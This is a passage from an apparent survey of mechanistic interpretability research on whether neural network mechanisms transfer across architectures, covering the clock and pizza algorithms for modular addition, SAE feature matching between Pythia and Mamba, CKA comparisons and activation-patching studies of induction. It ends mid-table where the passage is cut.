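Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They connect it to an older philosophical argument, made by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that on a naive account of computation almost any physical system implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is contrived, because the map still lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such algorithm explains much, because a good explanation must also help predict what the system will do in new situations.

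Their example is a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. There is no reason to expect this of a contrived map. Sutter and colleagues' own results fit the argument, because a map they tested had low accuracy on names it hadn't seen in training.

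This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove every rival. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are no new cases on which its explanations could differ. Allowing only linear maps isn't a complete answer either. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that represents a step of an algorithm nonlinearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. If a recurrent language model did the same, researchers using only linear maps could wrongly conclude that it lacked a transformer's algorithm.

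### The clock and the pizza

The best-studied case of rival explanations is modular addition, the task from Chughtai and colleagues' experiments in which sums start again from zero at a limit $p$. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out an algorithm for it that is now known as the clock.

To add 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, the network places each number on a circle, with 30° per hour. So 10 is at 300°, with coordinates $(0.5, -0.87)$, and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates $(0, 1)$. It then adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

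$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0.87$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = 0.5$$

The point $(0.87, 0.5)$ is at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Each possible answer scores higher the closer it is to this point, so 1 scores 1, 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1.

With 59 numbers on the circle, the runner-up would score 0.99, too close to the correct answer's score to separate the two reliably. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings. On a circle where consecutive numbers are 17 places apart, the same runner-up scores −0.24.

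In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) noticed that the multiplication depends on attention. They trained a standard one-layer transformer and another with constant attention, so it could only add the two numbers' positions on the circle. The second network also learned the task, but by a different method, which they called the pizza because it uses the inside of the circle.

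The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this is $(0.25, 0.07)$, at an angle of 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1 o'clock, it is $(-0.93, -0.25)$, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs with this sum lie on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do that with absolute values, which are easy for its neurons to compute.

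With $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $k$ sets the spacing, the two algorithms give answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The right answer scores 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, whereas in the clock algorithm it scores 1 for both pairs. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 can't be distinguished using this circle alone.

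When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Without the pizza result for comparison, 75% might have looked like decent support for the clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same problem with artificial data, where each algorithm's formulas explained 81% of the variation in scores generated with the other algorithm.

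The clock and pizza algorithms don't account for every network, either. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

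Each circle in the network gives a rough condition of this kind, that the answer lies in a certain stretch of the circle. Combining a few circles with different spacings leaves only one answer. The conditions have to be approximate when the limit is a prime number such as 59, because a prime can't be split into smaller factors.

The theory makes predictions. The number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of $p$, and McCracken and colleagues found this in both kinds of transformer and in MLPs. With a limit of 66, which does have factors, the networks preferred spacings that give exact remainders. The theory also says what neurons in the first layer should do. Each should add a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ with the same frequency $f$:

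$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{p} + \phi_a\right) + \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{p} + \phi_b\right)$$

McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons in MLPs with such waves and kept 100% accuracy across many training settings. In deeper transformers, this worked only for the first layer, because some later neurons also respond to $a+b$ directly.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same people, goes further and concludes that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. The researchers took the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and looked at the neurons' inputs. A clock should produce a thin circle there, but both networks produced the filled disc expected of a pizza.

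Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found an architecture that differs. If an MLP receives the two numbers side by side, rather than already added together, its neurons form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of a disc. They still count this as universality because the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

I don't think this fully settles the dispute, because Zhong and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs. They measured how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. Two networks can share a disc in the first layer and still differ in this way in their outputs. In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* still used this measure to distinguish the two algorithms, and its networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the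 clock side.

A similar dispute concerns Chughtai and colleagues' experiments, in which one algorithm seemed to work for many mathematical groups. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues later found a different mechanism in networks trained the same way on permutations. So the evidence for weak universality from those experiments is less secure than it first looked, unless the more abstract algorithm covers both mechanisms.

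### The level at which the finding transfers

Whether "the mechanism" of modular addition transfers depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Description | Example | How far it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | The network uses 3, 17 and 44 | Often not even to another training run |
| First-layer neurons | Each adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ | To every design McCracken and colleagues tested |
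| Combined inputs | The two positions add up to a point on a disc | To both attention designs, but not to an MLP that receives the numbers side by side |
| Algorithm | Clock or pizza | Depends on attention and width, according to Zhong and colleagues |
| Abstract algorithm | Several rough conditions leave one answer | To every design McCracken and colleagues tested |

The claim about single neurons transfers further than the more abstract choice between clock and pizza, so greater abstraction doesn't always help a description transfer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also found that each neuron uses one frequency, and that the phase of its output wave is twice that of its input waves. McCracken and colleagues' formulas imply this when a neuron treats $a$ and $b$ alike.

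An abstract description also omits details that help predict where a network will struggle. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. A programmer who knows the method knows what the code is for, but not where a particular version will be slow. Similarly, researchers need to know that a network uses the pizza algorithm, not just that it combines rough conditions, to predict that it will struggle with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

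Analyzing a network at the wrong level can also hide its mechanism. Earlier researchers had seen no clear pattern of frequencies in transformers that learned modular multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes such a network as a clock that works on logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals $3^2$ and 6 equals $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which equals 5. The network can multiply by adding the exponents, but the circles appear only if researchers order the numbers by exponent.

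*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to do ordinary base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours, rather than placing months on a circle of 12 and weekdays on a circle of 7, as one might expect. To find the month six months after August, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert that to February. The neurons respond in waves, as in the small networks, but the period of the waves needn't match the length of the cycle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding such a general mechanism is a reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as the model keeps using it.

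### Tests that separate rivals

Measuring accuracy rarely shows which explanation is right. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks for modular addition, built from different combinations of square and cosine waves, all approach perfect accuracy as they get wider. Testing on new inputs helps only if the rival explanations predict different results for them, as they did when Sutter and colleagues changed the names.

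A new intervention can make rival explanations predict different results where ordinary inputs don't, as in the XOR network. It needs a control because putting almost any activations into a broken circuit might improve its answers. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) transplants activations between separately discovered circuits for cyclic tasks. Some activations come from a run with the matching shift, such as "two days later", and others from a run with the wrong one, such as "three days later". If the explanation is right, only the matching activations should repair the answer.

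Errors are especially useful when an explanation predicts which ones will occur. Zhong and colleagues' full networks made no errors, because several circles compensated for one another. With only one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Damaging a network this way takes fairly little work, and the test could also work for other behaviours that have backup mechanisms.

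Retraining is more expensive, but it can show whether an architectural choice causes the difference. Zhong and colleagues mixed the learned attention pattern $M$ with a constant one $J$:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

"The Clock and the Pizza" describes many networks trained with $\alpha$, the weight on learned attention, set between 0 and 1. By the paper's measures, networks with low $\alpha$ used the pizza algorithm and those with high $\alpha$ used the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp switch between them. This is much better evidence about attention than a comparison of Pythia with Qwen, which also differ in their training data. But the switch came at a higher $\alpha$ in wider networks, so the claim that standard attention produces a clock is true only for a given width.

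## Finding the matching part in another architecture

SAE features, like attention heads, come in an arbitrary order, so researchers look for a transformer feature's counterpart in Mamba by comparing what the features respond to. Two features, one from each model, may be counterparts if they are active on the same words.

### Matching features one by one

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this for two small language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. (This is a different Wang from the one who worked out the IOI circuit.) The models are close in size, split text into the same tokens and learned from the same training data, so there are fewer other explanations for any difference between them. The comparison had three steps:

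1. Train an SAE on the residual stream after every layer. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, and each SAE has 24,576 features.
2. Run the same million tokens of web text through both models, and record how active each feature is on each token.
3. For each Pythia feature, calculate its correlation with every Mamba feature in every layer, and keep the highest.

The score for Pythia feature $i$ is

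$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i - \mu_i)(u_j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

where $v_i$ is the activation of the Pythia feature and $u_j$ that of Mamba feature $j$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each feature's mean and standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the two features rise and fall in exact proportion.

The average score was 0.74. To interpret this, one needs to know what the method would give without any difference in architecture. SAEs start from random values, so two SAEs trained on the same activations don't learn quite the same features. Two Pythia models that start from different random weights also differ. Wang, Ge and colleagues measured both effects:

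| Pythia's features compared with | What differs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained with another random seed | SAE training and the model's seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | SAE training, the model's training run and the architecture | 0.74 |

On these averages, changing the seed lowers the score by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02. Two SAEs for the same model already fall 0.19 short of a perfect score, so the measuring tool accounts for far more of the mismatch than the architecture does. If 0.81 is the best score this tool can give, Mamba reaches about 91% of it and the other Pythia model about 94%. Raw neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba, so the SAEs find something in common that a comparison of neurons doesn't show.

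The change of architecture may lower the score by more than 0.02. The search in Mamba covered 24 SAEs, while the search in the second Pythia model covered only 12, and the best of twice as many candidates tends to score higher. Searching in the other direction, from Mamba to Pythia, gave even higher scores, but Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more simple features, which are easy to match.

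The average also doesn't show how much individual features differed. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched about equally well in Mamba and in the other Pythia model. The change in score was between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90% of all the features, and outside that range for the other 29,000 or so. Wang, Ge and colleagues got similar but slightly lower results when they repeated the experiment with RWKV.

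### Simple features match best

More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a score above 0.95. Most features with scores close to 1 respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most of those below 0.2 had no clear meaning. To check the link with complexity, Wang, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from its ten strongest examples, and simpler features tended to match better.

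Correlation is partly to blame, because it penalises features that respond to the same thing with different strengths. Suppose two rare features are active on exactly the same tokens, each with a strength of 1 half the time and 5 the other half, but independently. Their correlation is about

$$\frac{(\text{mean strength})^2}{\text{mean squared strength}} = \frac{3^2}{(1^2 + 5^2)/2} \approx 0.69$$

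So a score of 0.69 could mean that two features respond to exactly the same words. The second Pythia model provides a baseline for interpreting these scores. If a complex feature scores 0.5 both there and in Mamba, there is no sign that the architecture made a difference.

Still, single-token features are the least surprising thing for the two models to share, because both receive the same tokens and have to represent them. A high average may therefore show that they share a vocabulary while revealing much less about whether they reason alike.

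Matched features also tend to lie at the same relative depth. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 usually has its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. Trott's relative version of the positional axis describes this kind of regularity. Researchers can start their search at the corresponding depth, but the rule is only approximate. In the search from Mamba to Pythia, Mamba's early layers matched slightly earlier Pythia layers than the rule predicts.

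### How far to trust the dictionaries

Later work on SAEs makes the 0.81 look both better and worse. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. Only 42% of features had a counterpart with nearly the same direction in the other SAE. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger dictionary, the figure was 30%. Some of the features without a counterpart were easy to interpret, so a feature that looks meaningful in one dictionary may be missing from another.

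However, these were TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation. Wang, Ge and colleagues used the older kind, which penalises feature activity instead. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on GPT-2, counting a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of other training runs. In the main TopK setting, 52% of features were stable, compared with 76–81% for the older kind, though the older SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. The SAEs used in the Pythia–Mamba comparison were therefore probably more reliable than Paulo and Belrose's headline figures suggest.

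Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions and often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. This may not contradict the finding that simple features match best, because "simple" covers both features for whole words, which were often stable, and features for fragments, which often weren't. The studies also used different kinds of SAE and different rules for matching.

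Although the unstable features didn't reappear individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. So if a Pythia feature has no match in Mamba, the Mamba SAE may have divided the same region differently.

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, published something close to a replication. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. Their measure was the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is:

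$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A pair counted as aligned if $J$ was above 0.35. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens would need to share about 52 of them. The best pair reached only 0.41, which would be about 58 shared tokens.

Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41, and they acknowledge that they had no baseline from random pairs. That baseline could matter a great deal, because two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens should score about 0.33 by chance. The dictionaries also differ in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The result is compatible with universality, but the 99.98% figure depends more on the threshold than on the models.

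Another option is to train one dictionary for both models, for example with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs both models' activations from one list of features. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary dense one and reports 18,940 shared features, 910 found only in the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 found only in the dense one. But it concludes that standard crosscoder training overestimates sharing when the models' activations are very different. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reserving some features for each model, so that training no longer pushes every feature to be shared.

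*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes translating the activations of several language models into a common space and training one SAE there. For 590 candidate features, the inputs that activated a feature most strongly in different models had a median overlap of 0.57. But the translation itself may create some of this agreement, as with flexible alignment maps.

### Comparing whole layers

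Researchers can also compare whole layers without identifying any features. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one works out how similar its activations are on every pair of inputs. CKA then measures how well these two patterns of similarity match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same apart from scale). With a row for each input and the averages subtracted, let $X$ and $Y$ be the two layers' activations. Then

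$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The layers can have different widths, and rotating the activations of either one changes nothing. Nobody has to decide which neuron corresponds to which, but CKA also can't locate a counterpart more precisely than a layer.

In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), Usama and Chang used CKA to compare 14 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 800 questions on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each question. They trained a probe on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and treated the first layer where the probe beat chance as the point of decision. The average CKA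 between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

Usama and Chang infer that findings about circuits that process the input, such as induction heads, should carry over to other architectures, while findings about later reasoning circuits probably won't. Their own control experiment is the best reason to doubt this. Untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, nearly as high as the 0.875 and higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. But untrained models have no induction heads, since these form during training. Random weights probably give similar activations to similar inputs, and that is enough for a high CKA. A score of 0.875 therefore can't establish that two models share a circuit.

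The other half of the inference is also doubtful, because the study elsewhere reports an average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. The result may depend heavily on where the decision point falls, and a probe shows when correctness becomes readable in the model rather than when its answer is determined.

Known circuits don't follow the pattern either. In Mamba, the most important layer for induction is layer 17 of 24, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's bottleneck for IOI is layer 39 of 48. Both layers are well past the middle, even though both tasks involve steps that resemble those in transformers. Depth is not the same as Usama and Chang's decision point, so these results don't refute the pattern. But all 14 of Usama and Chang's models are transformers, so their scores don't test transfer to a design like Mamba.

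CKA was higher when two models gave different answers than when they gave the same one (0.951 against 0.906), so similar activations didn't mean similar answers. It was also higher on hard questions, which at most 4 of the 14 models got right, than on easy ones (0.897 against 0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike.

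They also switched off individual attention heads in six models, using 30 questions that each model had answered correctly. In the four models they label as multi-head, the most influential head changed between 43% and 63% of the answers. In the two they label as grouped-query, it changed 20%. They conclude that the two designs distribute computation differently in a way that CKA can't detect.

However, two of the four models labeled "multi-head" belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which Venkatesh describes as grouped-query, and one of those two had the 63% result. So the experiment shows that single heads matter much more in some models than in others, but it doesn't show that the type of attention is the reason.

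### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of the interest in these scores comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind the data, even if one network learns from images and another from text. If so, counterparts should become easier to find as models improve.

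The best-known evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, the paper compared the ten most similar images according to a vision model with the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, and counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models had more pairs in common with the vision models.

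Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher similarity scores for uninteresting reasons. CKA between unrelated activations rises with the width of the layers when there are few inputs. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, repeated the whole search many times, and took a high percentile of the resulting scores, $\tau$, as the new zero:

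$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a real trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a $\tau$ of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.35 with a $\tau$ of 0.20. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.19, so the order reverses. This reversal can be misleading because $\tau$ may come mostly from layers where chance similarity is high, while the best real score comes from other layers. In one model family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA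 from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction. They regard convergence of the overall arrangement as an open question.

The evidence from shared neighbours depends on how many images are compared. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection from 1,024 images to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be any other car, but among millions of images the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to this finer comparison, and the overlap did stay stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Koepke and colleagues agree that the models share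 broad categories, but argue that real convergence would have to include the details.

They also found that recent language models no longer become more similar to vision models as they get better at reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) suggests one reason captions matter. Some language models represent different captions of the same scene less consistently than others do, which lowers CKA even if the models represent the scene itself similarly. Correcting for this inconsistency changed which models ranked as most similar. Noise in the SAEs obscures the similarity between Pythia and Mamba in much the same way.

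These disputes are mostly about comparing image models with text models. Two models trained on the same kind of data are much more alike. In Koepke and colleagues' larger collections, such pairs, including two sizes of one language model, kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. This is encouraging for anyone looking for matching parts across language models, but two sizes of one design are an easier case than two different architectures.

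### Similar but unused

Even a perfect match doesn't show that either model uses the matched feature. Suppose later layers read activations $h$ only through $Wh$, and a feature has direction $d$ with $Wd = 0$. Removing any amount $a$ of the feature changes nothing, because

$$W(h - a\,d) = Wh$$

Both models could contain this feature, perhaps as a by-product of something else, and it would still score 1.

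Usama and Chang looked for a case like this. They trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then tested it on other models. It was right 66% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more questions. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. This is suggestive, but the probe had found only a faint signal, so removing it might have had little effect anyway.

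CKA can also miss features that matter. In one of Koepke and colleagues' comparisons between vision and language models, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in the score. Two models could differ completely in a small direction that determines their answers and still score as almost identical. To find out whether two matched features do the same job, researchers have to change each one inside its own model and compare the effects on the output.

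## Testing whether matching parts work the same way

Two networks can give the same answer, and even have similar activations, but compute the answer in different ways. To compare their methods, researchers corrupt one piece of the input and then restore the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a place brings back the original answer, the activations there carried the information needed to produce it.

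### Where the answer comes back

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on associative recall, a simple memory task. This study is separate from Arora and Wu's work on circuits of neurons. The model is given a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys again, and must output that key's value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. Induction heads do the same kind of lookup in a transformer.

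The researchers trained small two-layer models of seven architectures on about 100,000 sequences, each with 32 pairs. All the models learned from the same data. They also shared one overall layout, except for the part that moves information between positions and Mamba's lack of MLPs. This makes the comparison much cleaner than one between two published language models. Each test had three steps:

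1. Run the model on an intact sequence and record its activations.
2. Replace the key that the question is about (here, the first C), so that the model can no longer tell which value belongs to C.
3. Run the altered sequence again, but put back the original activation between the two layers at one token: the key, the value (3) or the query (the last C).

If restoring the value is enough, the first layer has already recorded the preceding key at the value's position, and the second layer uses that record. This is how induction works in a transformer. If restoring the query is enough, the first layer has already finished the lookup. If restoring the key is enough, the second layer does everything.

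For the widest models, with 256 numbers in the residual stream, the probability of the right answer was as follows (in per cent):

| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

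Based alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, while DeltaNet is recurrent, like Mamba. One can express each result as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

At the value token, $R$ is 1 for attention and 0.006 for Mamba. At the query token, it is 1 for Mamba and slightly below 0 for attention. So the mechanisms differ at the level of layers. The transformer splits the lookup between two layers, and Mamba completes it in the first.

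If this is right, Mamba should be able to learn the task with one layer and the transformer shouldn't. Arora and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models. Mamba got 96.25% of answers right, better than its 91.25% with two layers, while the attention and Based models failed to learn the task.

Which of Mamba's layers does the lookup is less consistent. In a Mamba model of width 32, the answer was recovered at the key (70.9%) but not at the query (3.4%), so the second layer did the whole lookup. The claim that one layer does the whole lookup therefore held for both widths, but that layer was not always the first.

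### Inside Mamba's layer

The claim that one layer does the whole lookup leaves open how the layer does it. In a Mamba layer, the short convolution comes before the hidden state, so the layer could do both steps of induction by itself. The convolution could associate each key with its value, and the hidden state could retrieve the value later.

Arora and colleagues first tested whether Mamba needs its convolution, which normally covers four tokens. They retrained the model with convolutions covering three, two or one tokens, and with no convolution. Accuracy was near zero with no convolution or a one-token convolution, and jumped at two tokens, the smallest size that includes the previous token. This suggests that the convolution matters, but doesn't show what it does.

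They then replaced the key as before, but restored the output of the convolution inside the layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution had carried information about the key to the next key, the token just after the value. In "A 2 C 3 F", information about C and 3 would come together at F. The hidden state then makes the value available when C appears again. The tenth model moved information about the key to the value itself, in its second layer.

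The researchers therefore reversed their earlier conclusion. Mamba does perform a form of induction, because one component associates and another retrieves. They missed this in the first test because they looked only between the layers, after Mamba had already finished both steps.

Whether the two architectures "work the same way" depends on which of these questions one asks:

| Question | Attention | Mamba |
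|---|---|---|
| What are the steps? | Associate, then retrieve | Associate, then retrieve |
| How many layers do they take? | Two | Usually one |
| What makes the association? | Attention | A short convolution |
| Where do key and value come together? | At the value | Usually at the next key |

Only the first row matches. This is roughly what weak universality predicts, but showing it required an intervention inside the layer. In general, researchers have to look deep enough to separate the steps that their claim mentions. They need to intervene between the convolution and the hidden state to claim that both architectures associate and then retrieve, but they don't need to explain every channel of the convolution. If they claim only that both architectures can use a pair seen earlier, they don't need to look inside the networks.

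The retraining result is less secure than the intervention. Okpekpe and Orvieto argued in 2025 that much of Mamba's recall survives without the convolution if researchers tune the learning rate. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, checked this in tiny one-layer models with the same hidden-state size and the same training. Adding a convolution raised recall of 32 pairs from 0.15 to 0.59 in a design like Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, and from 0.52 to 0.98 in a relative of DeltaNet.

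Tuning the learning rate changed only one of these results. The relative of DeltaNet reached 0.87 without a convolution, which shrank the convolution's advantage to about 0.13. The Mamba-like design never got above 0.17 without a convolution. Boesch and Wee warn that their Mamba-2 trains less well than the official version, so these results don't fully answer Okpekpe and Orvieto.

The dispute is about whether a model can learn the task without the convolution, so it doesn't affect the finding about what the convolution does in models that have one.

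### When keys and values are far apart

In associative recall, each value directly follows its key, which suits a short convolution very well. To complete "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", a model has to connect "chicken" with "John", but in other sentences any number of words could separate such a pair.

Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall. A made-up grammar generates tree-structured strings in which some tokens are the "parents" of others. The model receives a string and must output the parent of one of its tokens. The distance between the two varies, so a rule like "look one token back" isn't enough. The grammar also makes some pairs more common than others, so models can partly predict the answer even after the researchers replace the key.

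Most architectures used the same mechanism as before. The answer was recovered at the value for attention and Based, and at the key or the query for Mamba and most of the others. Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture at every width. Storing the key at the value didn't help models generalise to pairs missing from their training data, either.

Without its convolution, Mamba learned nothing on the first task but still answered correctly 93.4% of the time on the second at width 256, slightly ahead of Based with its convolutions. The answer now came back mainly at the value token, between the layers, as in a transformer. So Mamba can learn the two-layer form of induction but usually doesn't when it has a convolution.

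Two Mamba models can use different mechanisms if their layers differ slightly or their tasks differ, so a finding from one may not hold in the other, just as it may not hold in a transformer.

### The off-by-one motif

Models trained on a single artificial task may not resemble a language model. But Wang, Ge and colleagues had already found the same detour through the next token in Mamba-130M, which learned from ordinary text. They used path patching, a kind of interchange intervention that lets a replaced activation affect the output only along chosen routes. For the pattern "A B ... A", they narrowed down the mechanism in three stages:

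1. They changed B and replaced the hidden state of one layer at a time, just before the second A. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect on the score for B, and layer 20 had a weaker one.
2. They replaced what entered layer 17's hidden state at each position. Only the position just after B mattered much.
3. They replaced what the convolution received there. Both A and B mattered, so the convolution was combining them at the token after B.

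In a transformer, a head copies information about A to B, and the induction head later reads it from there. Mamba does the equivalent at the token after B, which the researchers call the off-by-one motif. In the recall task, the token after the value is the next key, and nine of the ten small Mamba models used that position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that a convolution shifts each name one position forward in indirect object identification (IOI), which is consistent with the motif. Wang, Ge and colleagues also saw signs of this preference in IOI.

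Nobody knows why Mamba does this. Its design allows it to store the information at B, and the experiments with smaller convolutions suggest that the delay is optional. A convolution that covers only two tokens can't combine A and B at the position after B, because it no longer covers A. Models with that convolution still learned the recall task, so they presumably make the association at B or in some other way.

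Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This conclusion is fair if the algorithm is defined as "store neighbouring tokens together, then look them up", but not if the definition includes where to store them. They also analysed only one small model, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure how similar the two circuits are.

Because of this difference, someone who knew only the transformer circuit might erase the information at B in Mamba, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that Mamba doesn't use induction.

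### Multi-head and grouped-query attention

Two transformers should be easier to compare, because both have attention heads. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task fell by 80%. The table shows how many heads this took for three sizes of Pythia (multi-head attention) and three of Qwen2.5 (grouped-query attention).

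| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
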